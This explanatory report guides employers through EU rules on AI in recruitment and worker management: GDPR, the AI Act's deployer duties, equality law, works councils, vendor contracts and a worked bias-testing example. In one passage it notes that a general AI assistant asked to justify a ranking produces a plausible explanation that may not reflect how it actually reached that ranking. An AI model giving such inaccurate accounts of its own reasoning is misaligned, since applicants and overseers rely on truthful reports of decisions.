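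According to the CJEU, the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied in a way that lets the person understand which of their data it used and how. A complex formula is not enough, because most people could not learn anything from it. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.

The score that Dun & Bradstreet disclosed in the case differed from the result of the actual profiling. Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access and protecting trade secrets* notes that the duty to explain also covers such a discrepancy, because the person needs an accurate account to contest the decision.

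For the CV ranker, the answer could tell the applicant that the service compared the CV with five requirements for the maintenance job and found no evidence of experience with hydraulic systems, and that two years of such experience would have moved the application from 140th to about 50th place. A statement that "our software considers your skills and experience" would be too vague. The manufacturer can give the detailed answer only if the vendor can reconstruct the ranking, so the manufacturer should test this with an old application before someone asks.

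The problem is harder with the general assistant, because if a manager ranks applicants with it and later asks it for reasons, it will produce a plausible explanation that may not describe how it reached the ranking. The manufacturer could not safely present that explanation as the procedure actually applied, which is another good reason not to use the assistant for rankings.

Vendors may object that an explanation would reveal trade secrets. National law cannot categorically exclude access on that ground, as Lawyers Week's *CJEU C-203/22 Dun & Bradstreet Austria* reports. In a dispute, the company must give the contested information to the authority or court, which weighs both sides' interests. The same applies to information about other people, which could matter when explaining one applicant's rank would reveal something about other applicants.

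### The data protection impact assessment

Article 35 of the GDPR requires a data protection impact assessment before processing that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. This includes systematic and extensive evaluation of people by automated means, if decisions that significantly affect them are based on it. Those decisions don't have to be solely automated, so an employer usually needs an assessment for a CV ranker even if its recruiters make every decision themselves.

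The shift tool and the performance dashboard are likely to need an assessment too. In their guidelines on these assessments, the data protection authorities treat employees as vulnerable because their employer has power over them, and give systematic monitoring of staff as an example of high-risk processing.

The assessment must describe the processing, explain why it is necessary and proportionate, identify the risks to the people concerned and set out measures to reduce those risks. For the CV ranker, the risks include a false low score, a hidden disadvantage for one group and a recruiter who trusts the ranking too much. The employer must ask its data protection officer for advice, if it has one, and where appropriate seek the views of the people affected or their representatives. If a high risk remains, the employer must consult the data protection authority before the processing starts.

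The manufacturer bought its ranking service in 2025, so this assessment should already exist. If it does not, the company is in breach now, regardless of the AI Act's dates. The maximum fine for a missing assessment is €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For breaches of Article 22 of the GDPR or the right of access, it is €20 million or 4%. Because the manufacturer's turnover is €400 million, its maximum fines would be the fixed amounts, although actual fines are usually far lower.

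### The pending change to Article 22

In its separate data protection bill, also from November 2025, the Commission proposes to rewrite Article 22 as a list of cases in which companies may make solely automated decisions. The three cases would stay the same, but a company could rely on contractual necessity even if a human could have made the decision.

This would weaken the argument that 400 applications are few enough for people to read. But the employer would still have to show that the decision was necessary for entering into a contract, and a rejected applicant could still demand human review. The Commission also wants to let companies refuse access requests that people abuse for purposes other than protecting their data. Employers might try to use that to refuse requests from applicants who are preparing a discrimination claim.

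Parliament and the Council do not appear to have adopted the bill by early December 2026, so the current Article 22 still applies.

### Discrimination by software

EU directives prohibit discrimination in employment on grounds of sex, racial or ethnic origin, religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation. They cover recruitment, pay, promotion and dismissal, whether or not the employer uses AI.

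Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral criterion puts one of these groups at a particular disadvantage, even if nobody intended it, unless the employer can show that the criterion is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. Suppose the CV ranker marks down applicants with gaps in their employment. It treats men and women alike, but women will tend to rank lower if more of them have taken time off to care for children. The manufacturer would have to show why an unbroken record is necessary for the job. Pointing to a link the software had found between unbroken records and past hiring would not help much, because earlier managers may simply have preferred such applicants.

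An applicant rarely knows how an employer made its choice, so the directives shift part of the burden of proof. The applicant must first establish facts from which a court may presume discrimination. The employer must then prove that it did not discriminate.

Two older rulings of the Court of Justice suggest how this might work with opaque software. In Danfoss (1989), employees could not tell how their employer had set individual pay supplements. The court held that if women earned less on average across a relatively large number of employees, the employer had to prove that its system was not discriminatory. In Meister (2012), a rejected software developer wanted to know whether the employer had hired someone else, and on what criteria. The court held that the equality directives gave the developer no right to that information, but that national courts could consider a refusal to disclose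 anything when deciding whether to presume discrimination.

Dun & Bradstreet gives applicants a right to some of the information that Meister did not. When Article 22 applies, an applicant can use the GDPR to find out how the software treated their own data, then use the answer in an equality claim. They still have no general right to see how it treated other applicants, which they would need to show a pattern of discrimination. Employers can look for such patterns themselves, but they may need sensitive data to do so.

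No EU court seems to have ruled yet that a CV-ranking product discriminated against applicants. The closest decisions concern job advertisements. In February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Meta had discriminated by sex because Facebook's algorithm showed advertisements for some jobs mostly to men and others mostly to women, although the advertisers had not asked for this. France's Defender of Rights reached a similar conclusion that October. Neither decision is binding in the way a court judgment is, and both concerned the platform rather than the employers. But an employer that advertises only through such a platform may fail to reach many potential applicants of one sex.

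In December 2020 a court in Bologna ruled on worker-management software much like the manufacturer's shift tool. It found that the delivery company Deliveroo had discriminated indirectly through the software it used to rank riders. Riders who missed a booked session or cancelled it late lost priority when choosing later ones. The software did not account for their reasons, so it treated someone on strike like someone who had failed to turn up. If the manufacturer's tool lowers a worker's reliability score after every absence, it could disadvantage disabled workers in the same way.

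An employer cannot expect to avoid liability by blaming the vendor. In 2004 Germany's Federal Labour Court held an employer responsible for a discriminatory job advertisement that the public employment agency had placed for it. A company that lets a vendor's software choose its shortlist is in a similar position, although the case did not involve AI.

### Works councils in Germany and France

A 2002 EU directive requires member states to give workers' representatives in larger companies the right to be informed and consulted about decisions likely to substantially change how work is organised. Countries have applied it very differently.

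German works councils have some of the strongest rights. Under section 87(1) no. 6 of the Works Constitution Act, an employer needs the council's agreement to introduce technology designed to monitor staff behaviour or performance. The courts apply this to any technology capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends. If the two sides cannot agree, a conciliation committee decides. The manufacturer's dashboard and shift tool clearly fall under this rule. Applicants are not yet employees, but the CV ranker may also fall under it because it can record how individual recruiters work.

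German legislators added rules on AI in 2021. Employers must inform the works council in good time when they plan to use AI. The council may call in an expert to assess the system without proving that it needs one. Its right to approve guidelines for selecting staff also applies when the employer uses AI to draw them up.

The council's rights depend on how the company supplies the tool. In a case decided by the Hamburg Labour Court in January 2024, an employer had let staff use ChatGPT in a browser through their own private accounts and had issued rules for its use. The works council asked the court to stop this and lost. The employer had no access to the data in those accounts, so it could not use them to monitor staff. The manufacturer could not count on the same result for an assistant with company accounts, because administrators can often see who uses it and how.

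In France, companies with at least 50 employees must consult their elected staff committee before they introduce new technology. They must also inform the committee in advance about recruitment methods and automated personnel management. The committee's opinion does not bind the employer, but courts can enforce the duty to consult. In February 2025 a court in Nanterre ordered a company to suspend several AI tools until the consultation was complete. The company called the project a pilot, but the judge treated it as an early stage of introducing the tools because employees were already using them.

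The manufacturer's Irish workers have weaker rights than its German workers. Employees in Irish companies with at least 50 staff can obtain an information and consultation arrangement, but they generally have to ask for one. The manufacturer could therefore need the works council's agreement to use a shift tool in Germany, but need hardly any formal discussion to use the same tool in Ireland. If it has a European Works Council, it may also need to consult that council about a tool it introduces in both countries.

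Consulting workers may also make the tools work better. *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* (Aloisi and De Stefano, 2026) cites an OECD experiment in three German firms in which consultation preserved the productivity gains and improved job quality. Three firms are too few to prove much, especially since German managers are used to works councils.

### Italy's law on AI at work

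Italy has gone further than most member states by passing a national AI law, Law 132/2025, in force since October 2025. Article 11 requires AI at work to be safe, reliable and transparent, and to respect workers' dignity and privacy. Employers must tell workers when they use AI, and must not use it in a way that discriminates. The law also created an observatory at the labour ministry to study how AI affects employment.

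The duty to inform refers to an existing Italian decree on automated systems used in hiring, assigning tasks, monitoring and dismissal. In 2023 legislators limited that decree to fully automated systems, so it is debatable whether an employer must give the full information when a manager makes the final decision with an AI score. Disclosing the tool anyway is safer. The manufacturer has no staff in Italy, but it would have to deal with this duty if it opened a plant there, even before December 2027.

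### The Platform Work Directive

The EU's most detailed rules on automated management are in Directive (EU) 2024/2831, the Platform Work Directive. They apply to digital labour platforms, such as delivery and ride-hailing apps, which organise paid work by individuals at a customer's request. About 43 million people in the EU work through apps, according to Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*.

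One part of the directive deals with employment status. As Digital Policy Alert's *Implemented Platform Work Directive including regulation of employment status* explains, the law presumes that a person is an employee when the facts indicate control and direction by the platform, and the platform must prove otherwise. The rules on automated management cover genuinely self-employed people as well. Among other things, platforms must:

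- refrain from processing data on a person's emotional state or private conversations, from the start of the selection procedure
- explain which automated systems they use to monitor people or make decisions about them
- have a human take any decision to suspend or close someone's account
- explain significant decisions and let people ask for a human review
- evaluate the effects of their systems at least every two years, with workers' representatives involved

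The rule on closing accounts is stricter than the GDPR because it requires a human decision even when the worker consents to an automated one or automation is necessary for the contract. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive* (2026) also lists the right to contest decisions that affect working conditions.

The shift tool does not make the manufacturer a platform, because the manufacturer uses it to schedule its own staff and does not sell their services to customers on request. But if the factory books temporary workers through an app, the app's operator may be a platform.

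Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. Only four did so on time, according to Stawiska (2026) and Haász (2026). Haász links the story to Italy, Estonia, Slovakia and Lithuania. A day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli had counted only Italy, Estonia and Slovakia, and found that about half of the remaining countries were debating bills. Stawiska also reports union warnings that other governments plan to weaken existing labour laws.

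Eurofound's *Germany advances transposition of the EU Platform Work Directive* (2026) reports that the German government had published no draft law to implement the directive by late September and did not plan to extend the rules beyond platform work. Szabová's *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive* (2026) reports that the Czech Republic had a draft, with the main provisions expected to start on 1 January 2027.

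The delay matters because a directive generally creates duties for private companies only through national law. A rider in Germany cannot enforce the new rules directly against a platform, although German courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can. Platforms must still comply with the GDPR. In November 2024 the Italian data protection authority fined Foodinho, a company in the Glovo delivery group, €5 million for breaches that included some in its automated management of riders.

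### Plans for rules covering all workers

Ordinary employees have no equivalent of the Platform Work Directive. Aloisi and De Stefano argue that the GDPR and the AI Act do not fill the gap, because a system can comply with data protection law and still set unreasonable targets or unfair schedules, and the Act does not cover software that falls outside its definition of AI. *Regulating AI at Work* (2026), an Oxford policy brief, also says that current workplace rules leave the harms of managing people by algorithm largely unaddressed. This criticism is stronger for management than for hiring. A rejected applicant can already use Article 22 of the GDPR and equality law, but neither gives a warehouse worker much help against a target that is equally exhausting for everyone. Health and safety law and works councils can help, depending on the country.

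Parliament called for a directive on algorithmic management in December 2025, and the Commission plans to cover the subject in a Quality Jobs Act. From July to September 2026, the Commission consulted employers' organisations and trade unions on making automated decisions more transparent and protecting employees from excessive monitoring, according to its *Commission opens second-phase consultation on Quality Jobs Act* (2026). In August, DLA Piper's *The EU Quality Jobs Act* noted that the Commission had not yet confirmed whether it would propose one directive or several laws.

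Pape (2026), in *Towards a quality jobs act*, reports that BusinessEurope, which represents employers, warns against excessive regulation, while the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) wants binding rules that keep humans in control. The ETUC criticised the consultation for often offering non-legislative options.

At the end of November, Aloisi and De Stefano wrote that Roxana Mînzatu, the responsible Commission vice-president, hoped the Commission would adopt its proposal for a directive in early December. Parliament and the Council would still have to negotiate it. The Platform Work Directive took five years to go from the Commission's proposal, in December 2021, to the deadline for national laws. On the same timetable, a directive proposed in December 2026 would apply to employers at the end of 2031, four years after the AI Act's high-risk duties.

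## Preparing for the duties that start on 2 December 2027

For most employers, preparing for December 2027 means preparing to comply with Article 26 of the AI Act, which sets out what deployers of high-risk systems must do. The legacy rule may initially exempt the manufacturer's CV-ranking service, shift tool and dashboard. The company should prepare anyway, because a vendor's redesign could end the exemption at short notice.

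National market surveillance authorities will check compliance, and deployers must cooperate with them. Equality bodies can also obtain documents that an employer keeps under the Act. Under Article 77, as amended by the Omnibus, these bodies ask the market surveillance authority, which requests the documents from the employer if necessary. The manufacturer's AI Act records could therefore reach a body that is investigating discrimination.

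Nobody has had to comply with Article 26 yet, so there are no inspection reports to learn from, but some failures are easy to predict from the wording of the duties.

### Following the provider's instructions

Deployers must take technical and organisational measures to ensure they use a system according to its instructions. Under Article 13, the instructions must explain the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks, the data it needs, how people should oversee it, and how to store and read its logs.

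Most recruiters will never open the vendor's instructions, so HR has to turn them into a page of working rules and, where possible, software settings. Suppose the vendor has tested its ranking only on CVs in German and English. The company should automatically route CVs in other languages to a recruiter, because recruiters trying to fill a vacancy won't look for a warning deep in the instructions. Failures are most likely after an update, when the vendor has revised its instructions but the company's rules still describe the old version.

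### Choosing competent overseers

An employer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It can decide how to organise this. The manufacturer might name one experienced recruiter in each country to oversee the CV ranker, and a deputy to cover holidays.

Authority means that the overseer can set the ranking aside, or stop using the tool, without first persuading the hiring manager. Support includes time. An overseer with 40 open vacancies and one hour a week has 90 seconds a week for each, and a training certificate will not persuade an inspector that this is enough. Even a well-supported overseer may miss the tool's mistakes, so appointing one is not enough on its own.

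### Checking the input data

Employers must ensure that the data they put into a system, as far as they control it, is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. A company that rents a CV ranker controls the job requirements it enters, the questions on its application form and any records of past hiring that it uploads, but not the vendor's training data.

The shift tool carries more risk here because almost all its data comes from the manufacturer. If a faulty clock at the Irish plant records everyone on the early shift as ten minutes late, the tool will rate those workers as unreliable. If the payroll system exports absences without reasons, sick leave will look the same as failing to turn up. The people who maintain these records often don't know that an AI system uses them, so they don't think to warn HR when the records are wrong.

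### Monitoring the tool and stopping it

Employers must monitor a high-risk system on the basis of its instructions and pass relevant information to the provider. If they have reason to think that the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff follow the instructions, they must tell the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay, and suspend use.

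An employer with no other way to do the work is unlikely to suspend a tool. Without the ranking, someone would have to read all 400 applications for a vacancy, so the manufacturer should decide in advance who that would be. It should also decide what would trigger a suspension, such as a sudden fall in the share of women on shortlists. Otherwise whoever notices the problem will have to decide, probably in the middle of a recruitment round.

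### Reporting serious incidents

The definition of "serious incident" in Article 3(49) covers malfunctions that lead to a breach of EU rules protecting fundamental rights, as well as those that cause injury. If a fault in the CV ranker had ranked applications from women lower, the manufacturer would probably have to report it. The definition sets no minimum number of people affected, so it is unclear whether one unlawful rejection is enough.

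An employer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider, then any importer or distributor and the market surveillance authority. If it cannot reach the provider, it must itself report the incident under Article 73, in most cases within 15 days of becoming aware of it. If an employer fails to report an incident, the most likely reason is that it did not recognise it as one. For example, its legal department may defend a discrimination claim without asking whether software contributed to the decision.

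The manufacturer shouldn't assume that its vendor will tell the right authority. Under the Omnibus, a vendor that built both the general assistant and the underlying model reports serious incidents to the AI Office, which informs the authority in the vendor's member state. If the vendor is in Ireland, the German authority may hear about an incident at the German plant only from the manufacturer.

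### Keeping logs

Employers must keep any logs under their control that a high-risk system generates automatically for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose requires it. Vendors of cloud software usually store these logs on their own servers, and may delete them after 90 days by default or close the customer's access when the contract ends.

Six months may also be too short to protect the employer. In Ireland, a rejected applicant generally has six months to bring a discrimination claim, which can be extended to twelve for good reason. The tool may have ranked the application weeks before the rejection, so a company that deletes logs after exactly six months could lose the relevant ones before the claim arrives. In Germany, applicants must normally make a written claim within two months of the rejection. Since the GDPR forbids keeping personal data longer than necessary,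 the manufacturer could set a longer period in Ireland than in Germany and record its reasons.

### Informing workers and applicants

Before using a high-risk system at the workplace, an employer must tell the affected workers and their representatives that the workers will be subject to it. Telling only the works council is not enough, and where German law requires the council's agreement, the employer must still obtain it. For the shift tool, the manufacturer must inform everyone whose shifts it plans, including people on long-term leave whose shifts it will plan when they return. Employers are likely to forget this duty when an update makes a tool they already use high-risk, because they tend not to treat an update as a new system.

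Under Article 26(11), an employer must also inform anyone about whom a high-risk system makes decisions or helps to make them. This covers applicants. According to recital 93, the notice should include the system's purpose, the type of decision and the right to an explanation. For the CV ranker it could read:

> We use AI software to rank applications for this job. A recruiter reads every application and can see the ranking when deciding whom to invite. If we reject you, you can ask us to explain what part the software played.

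The second sentence must be true, and it would be false if recruiters read only the top 30. People who apply through a job board or an agency won't see a notice on the company's careers page, so the manufacturer should repeat it in the email that confirms each application.

### The evidence file

An employer that collects evidence of compliance as it goes along will find it much easier to answer an inspector, although Article 26 does not require a compliance file.

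| Duty | What an inspector could ask to see |
|---|---|
| Follow the instructions | The current instructions, the company's own rules based on them, and dated records of the settings |
| Assign overseers | Their names and training, the time they have for the task, and their written authority to overrule or stop the tool |
| Check input data | A list of data sources, the results of spot checks, and corrections |
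| Monitor and suspend | Monitoring reports, the agreed triggers for suspension, and the reasons for any decision to carry on |
| Report serious incidents | A register with the times of each report, including cases the company decided not to report |
| Keep logs | A log from six months ago, and the reasons for the chosen retention period |
| Inform workers | Dated notices, lists of recipients, and letters to employee representatives |
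| Inform applicants | Copies of the notice in each language and for each way of applying |

### Explaining a decision under Article 86

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer bases a decision about them on the output of a high-risk Annex III system. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them and they believe it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. A rejected applicant who suspects discrimination should qualify without first proving it. People probably cannot use this right before December 2027, and it does not cover tools that the legacy rule still exempts.

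Under Article 86, the employer must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right to an explanation in the Dun & Bradstreet judgment is limited to solely automated decisions, but Article 86 also covers decisions that a person makes with the help of AI, which is how most employers would describe their hiring. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. It sets no deadline, but one month is a sensible target, since many applicants will also request their data in the same letter, and the GDPR generally gives employers one month to respond to that request.

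Suppose the vendor replaces the CV ranker's model in March 2028, which ends the exemption, and a rejected applicant asks for an explanation in May. The manufacturer might write:

> You applied in April for the post of maintenance technician. We received 85 applications and invited eight people to an interview. We used AI software to compare each application with the five requirements in our advertisement and rank them. It ranked yours 31st. It found that you met four of the requirements but had not shown experience with hydraulic systems, which made up a quarter of the score. A recruiter, who could see the ranking and was free to depart from it, then read all 85 applications. Two of the people we invited were outside the software's top eight. In your case the recruiter agreed with the software's assessment. Your CV mentions work on presses but not whether you maintained their hydraulics,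 and the technician will have to do this alone on night shifts. That was the main reason for our decision. The recruiter did not count the two-year gap in your employment against you, and the software's supplier has confirmed that the ranking ignores such gaps. If you do have experience with hydraulics, please tell us by 15 June and a different recruiter will look at your application again. You can also complain to the authority that supervises the AI Act.

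Offering a second look takes little effort and may prevent a dispute, though Article 86 does not require it. For the rest of the letter, the company needs the vendor's breakdown of the score, the ranking as it stood in April, and the reasons the recruiter wrote down at the time. If the recruiter's note says only "not suitable", the company cannot honestly write the third paragraph.

Such a detailed letter could help the applicant bring a discrimination claim, so the company's lawyers may object to it. But a reply that the company "carefully considered all applications with the support of modern technology" would not satisfy Article 86, and after the Meister ruling, saying too little can also count against the company in court.

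### Who must assess the impact on fundamental rights

Article 27 requires some deployers to assess, before first using a high-risk system, how it may affect people's fundamental rights. The duty applies to public bodies and to private companies that provide public services. It also applies to companies that use AI to assess people's creditworthiness, or to assess risks and set prices for life and health insurance.

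Most private employers do not belong to any of these groups. The manufacturer therefore does not need this assessment for any of its five tools. A bank needs one for its credit scoring but not for its CV ranker.

A private hospital that uses AI to rank nurses' applications probably needs a fundamental rights impact assessment under Article 27. Recruitment is not a public service, but for private companies that provide public services, the duty depends on what the company does rather than what the tool does. Recital 96 gives education, healthcare, social services, housing and the administration of justice as examples of public services, but the Act does not define the term, so a bus company that runs routes for a city would be wise to assume that Article 27 applies to it.

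The assessment must describe how the deployer will use the system, how often and for how long, as well as the people it may affect and the specific harm it could cause them. It must also explain who will oversee the system and what the deployer will do if harm occurs, including how people can complain. The deployer must then notify the market surveillance authority of the results.

Much of this overlaps with a data protection impact assessment, so in the Omnibus the European Union allowed deployers to refer to the relevant sections of that assessment or copy parts of it into the new one. It also told the AI Office to produce a questionnaire that allows such references, but set no deadline. The hospital's existing assessment will probably cover the risk of a false low score. It may not cover how often recruiters use the ranking or how a nurse can complain about it, in which case the hospital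 would have to add both.

Employers outside Article 27 must still use the provider's instructions when they carry out a data protection impact assessment, under Article 26(9). The manufacturer should revise its assessment of the CV ranker once the vendor supplies those instructions.

### What to ask vendors

An employer cannot meet these duties from its own files, because the instructions, the logs and the reasons for a score all come from the vendor. The manufacturer should put the same questions to each of its HR vendors in writing:

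- Do you consider this product high-risk, and do you accept the role of provider?
- When did you first sell this type and model in the EU, and what have you changed since?
- When will you complete the conformity assessment, and which uses and settings will it cover?
- When will we receive the instructions for use, in German and in English?
- Where do you store the logs, and when do you delete them?
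- Can you show us how the system arrived at one particular person's score?
- How will you tell us about faults that other customers discover?

The manufacturer should test the question about one person's score by asking the vendor to explain how an application from last year was ranked. A vendor that can't do this now may be able to by December 2027, but the contract should then give the date by which it will.

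### What to put in the contract

The answers are of little use if the salesperson who gave them leaves, so the important ones belong in the contract. Useful terms would require the vendor to:

- deliver the instructions by a fixed date, and new ones before each update that affects them
- give 90 days' notice of design changes, and state whether it considers each one significant
- keep the logs for the period the employer chooses, and hand them over in a readable format when the contract ends
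- supply the reasons for an individual score within ten working days
- report serious faults within a day or two, and help with any inspection
- let the employer stop using the tool without paying for it if an authority orders this or the vendor misses its compliance date

These periods are suggestions, because the Act does not set any. Allowing ten working days to supply the reasons behind a score would leave the manufacturer about two weeks of the month to write to the applicant.

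A contract can settle who pays for a failure, but it cannot transfer the employer's duties under Article 26. If the vendor deletes logs that the employer should have kept, an authority may accept that the employer had no control over them. It is less likely to accept this if the employer signed terms that allowed the deletion.

A company with 2,000 staff may be unable to change a large software group's standard terms, but it can ask for the same commitments in the product documentation. It has the most influence shortly before a renewal. If the employer becomes a provider, it has a further argument, because the Omnibus added breaches of the cooperation duties in Article 25(2) and (4) to the offences that can be fined.

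### Standards: one of ten areas

Vendors will often answer such questions by naming a standard. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists ten areas for which the Commission requested harmonised standards, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. So far, only one of the ten areas, quality management, has a harmonised standard.

That standard is EN 18286. According to Digital Policy Alert, CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, after a Commission decision appeared in the Official Journal. Some sources therefore date the standard to July and others to October. The later date matters more because the presumption of compliance began only then. If a vendor follows the standard, an authority that doubts the vendor's compliance must now disprove it.

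CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes EN 18286 as a standard for organisations in any sector that provide AI systems. An employer that only uses such systems does not have to implement it. The employer can treat a vendor's compliance as a good sign about how the vendor runs its business, but the standard covers the vendor's processes and gives no presumption that a CV ranker is accurate or free of bias.

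Some vendors will instead offer a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. The European Commission considers that standard useful but says its goals and definitions do not match those of the quality management system that the Act requires. Each harmonised standard comes with an annex that maps its clauses to the Act. The manufacturer can ask the vendor which of the Act's requirements its chosen standard covers and how the vendor will meet the rest.

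The remaining standards may come too late to help vendors much. EN 18286 took 94 days to get from adoption to legal effect. At that pace, CEN and CENELEC would have to adopt the others by about the end of August 2027 for them to have legal effect by 2 December, and vendors would then have no time left to apply them. One case is weak evidence of how long the others will take, and vendors can work from drafts. They can also show compliance in their own documentation, without a standard.

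The process has been criticised for its lack of transparency as well as its pace. On 27 November 2026 the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more transparency in how the standards bodies develop AI standards (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

### Guidance for deployers

Employers need guidance on Article 26 more than they need technical standards. The original Act required the Commission to write guidelines on the requirements for high-risk systems and on Article 25. The Omnibus added Article 26 to that list but set no date for the guidance. It set a deadline of 1 August 2027 for guidelines on AI in regulated products, whose makers have until August 2028 to comply. Deployers have only recital 40, under which the Commission should have supporting measures in place "in due time".

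In its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), published in May, the European Commission also promised guidelines on the obligations of providers and deployers. It does not appear to have issued a draft on deployers by early December. The classification guidelines missed their deadline, so an employer should not build its timetable around the promised ones.

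Employers would gain little by waiting for guidelines. These might settle what counts as a serious incident in hiring or how much time an overseer needs, but employers will have to name overseers and keep logs regardless. Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) advised businesses in June to develop suitable governance frameworks, while the classification guidelines were still open for comment.

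### A schedule for the manufacturer

The schedule depends on the German works council and the CV ranker's contract, neither of which the manufacturer fully controls. The manufacturer should already have the council's agreement for the shift tool and the dashboard, but overseers, logs and new monitoring reports will probably require changes to it. Suppose the CV ranker's contract renews on 1 July 2027 unless one side gives three months' notice.

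The new procedures should run for two months before the deadline, so the works council's agreement needs to be in place by the end of September. If the talks fail, a conciliation committee could easily take three months, which means the company must know by the end of June whether it has a deal. The company should start the talks in January to allow six months for them. Notice on the vendor's contract is due by 31 March, so the vendor's answers have to arrive by the end of February.

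| When | What the manufacturer does |
|---|---|
| December 2026 | Completes the inventory, puts one person in charge of each tool, and saves evidence of each tool's first EU sale and current version |
| January 2027 | Sends the questions to vendors and opens talks with the works council |
| By the end of February | Compares the answers and tests whether the CV ranker's vendor can explain an old score |
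| By 31 March | Agrees new terms for the CV ranker or gives notice |
| April to June | Chooses overseers, drafts the rules for each tool, and concludes the works council talks or calls in the conciliation committee |
| July to September | Receives the vendors' instructions, revises its data protection impact assessments, trains the overseers, and checks for new standards and guidance |
| October | Starts the new procedures, fills one vacancy without the ranking, retrieves an old log, and writes a trial explanation |
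| November | Corrects what went wrong, informs staff in both countries, and publishes the notice to applicants |
| 2 December 2027 | Applies Article 26 to every high-risk tool that the legacy rule does not exempt |

The Irish plant needs less time because its staff have weaker consultation rights, but the manufacturer should not wait until November to start there. Irish managers will use the same shift tool and may spot problems with its data that do not come up in the German talks.

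The vendors' instructions are the most likely item to arrive late, because vendors are waiting for standards. The manufacturer should therefore decide at the start of October what to do about each tool. If the legacy rule exempts the tool, the manufacturer can keep using it without the new instructions. If the rule does not exempt it and the vendor cannot show that it will complete the conformity assessment in time, the manufacturer should plan to do the tool's work by hand from 2 December.

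## Testing for bias and making human oversight work

A recruiter who reads applications one at a time cannot see whether a CV ranker tends to place women or ethnic minorities lower. To detect that pattern, the employer has to compare overall results by group, which requires knowing which group each applicant belongs to. Data protection law makes this difficult for ethnicity or health. The Omnibus therefore added Article 4a to the AI Act. It allows employers to process such data exceptionally to find and correct bias.

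### What Article 4a permits

The GDPR generally forbids processing "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, health, religion, trade union membership and sexual orientation. Explicit consent is one exception, but it rarely works in hiring. Article 4a of the AI Act offers employers another option.

The original AI Act gave this permission only to providers of high-risk systems. Legislators extended it to deployers because bias can also result from what deployers do with a system (recital 9 of the Omnibus). Employers have been able to rely on Article 4a since 27 July 2026 because it is in Chapter I of the Act, which the delay did not affect.

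For deployers it is only a permission. Article 4a(2) expressly creates no obligation to look for bias, so the manufacturer does not breach the article by never testing its CV ranker. But the company can be liable under equality law for a discriminatory ranking, whether or not it has tested for bias.

Sex and age are not special categories of personal data, so an employer can test for sex and age bias under the GDPR's ordinary rules, without relying on Article 4a. Most employers should start with these tests.

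### The six conditions

The processing must be strictly necessary to detect or correct bias that is likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or to lead to unlawful discrimination. The employer must also meet all six conditions in Article 4a(1). The table shows how the manufacturer might meet them when testing whether its CV ranker disadvantages ethnic minorities.

| Condition | What the manufacturer might do |
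|---|---|
| (a) Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective | Test with invented CVs first, and record what they could not answer |
| (b) Technical limits on re-use, and state-of-the-art security and privacy measures such as pseudonymisation | Store the answers under code numbers, outside the system that recruiters use |
| (c) Strict, documented access for authorised people bound to confidentiality | Name two analysts and log each time they open the file |
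| (d) No transfer to other parties, and no access for them | Export the rankings from the vendor's system and compare them in-house |
| (e) Deletion once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends, whichever comes first | Set a deletion date before collecting anything |
| (f) An explanation in the GDPR processing records of why this data was strictly necessary and other data would not do | Write the explanation before the test starts |

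Condition (d) may cause the most trouble, because a company without a statistician will want to bring one in from outside. The GDPR distinguishes between third parties and contractors who process data on a company's instructions, but Article 4a refers only to "other parties", which may include such contractors. To be safe, the company could have an outside expert write the calculation and its own staff run it.

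The employer must also collect the data. Applicants can decline to state their ethnicity, and those who answer may differ from those who don't. Guessing ethnicity from names does not avoid the rules on sensitive data, because the Court of Justice held in 2022 that data which indirectly reveals a sensitive fact is also sensitive.

Read literally, the legacy rule would also remove the permission in Article 4a for exempt tools. The legislators are very unlikely to have wanted to stop employers from testing the oldest tools, but a company that plans to use ethnicity data could avoid the dispute over how to read the rule by running its test before December 2027.

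### A test worked by hand

Suppose 600 men and 400 women apply to the manufacturer in a year. The CV ranker places 180 of the men and 84 of the women high enough to advance.

- Men: 180 ÷ 600 = 30%
- Women: 84 ÷ 400 = 21%
- Selection ratio: 21 ÷ 30 = 0.70

Women therefore advance at 70% of the men's rate. A two-proportion z-test measures how easily chance could produce such a gap. If sex made no difference, the best estimate of the common rate would be 264 out of 1,000, or 26.4%. The standard error, which is the typical size of a gap due to chance alone, would then be:

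√(0.264 × 0.736 × (1/600 + 1/400)) ≈ 0.0285

Dividing the actual gap of 0.09 by 0.0285 gives a z-score of about 3.2. Statisticians conventionally call a result significant if its z-score is above 1.96 or below -1.96, which would happen by chance about one time in 20. A gap at least as large as this one, in either direction, would happen by chance less than twice in 1,000 times.

Chance is therefore a poor explanation, but the test does not identify a better one. It doesn't even establish that the ranker treats men and women differently, as this breakdown of the same applicants shows:

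| | Men who advance | Women who advance |
|---|---|---|
| Factory jobs | 150 of 300 (50%) | 55 of 110 (50%) |
| Office jobs | 30 of 300 (10%) | 29 of 290 (10%) |
| All jobs | 180 of 600 (30%) | 84 of 400 (21%) |

Within each type of job, men and women do equally well. The gap arises because more of the women applied for office jobs, where competition was tougher. The manufacturer should compare applicants for similar jobs before concluding that the software caused the gap.

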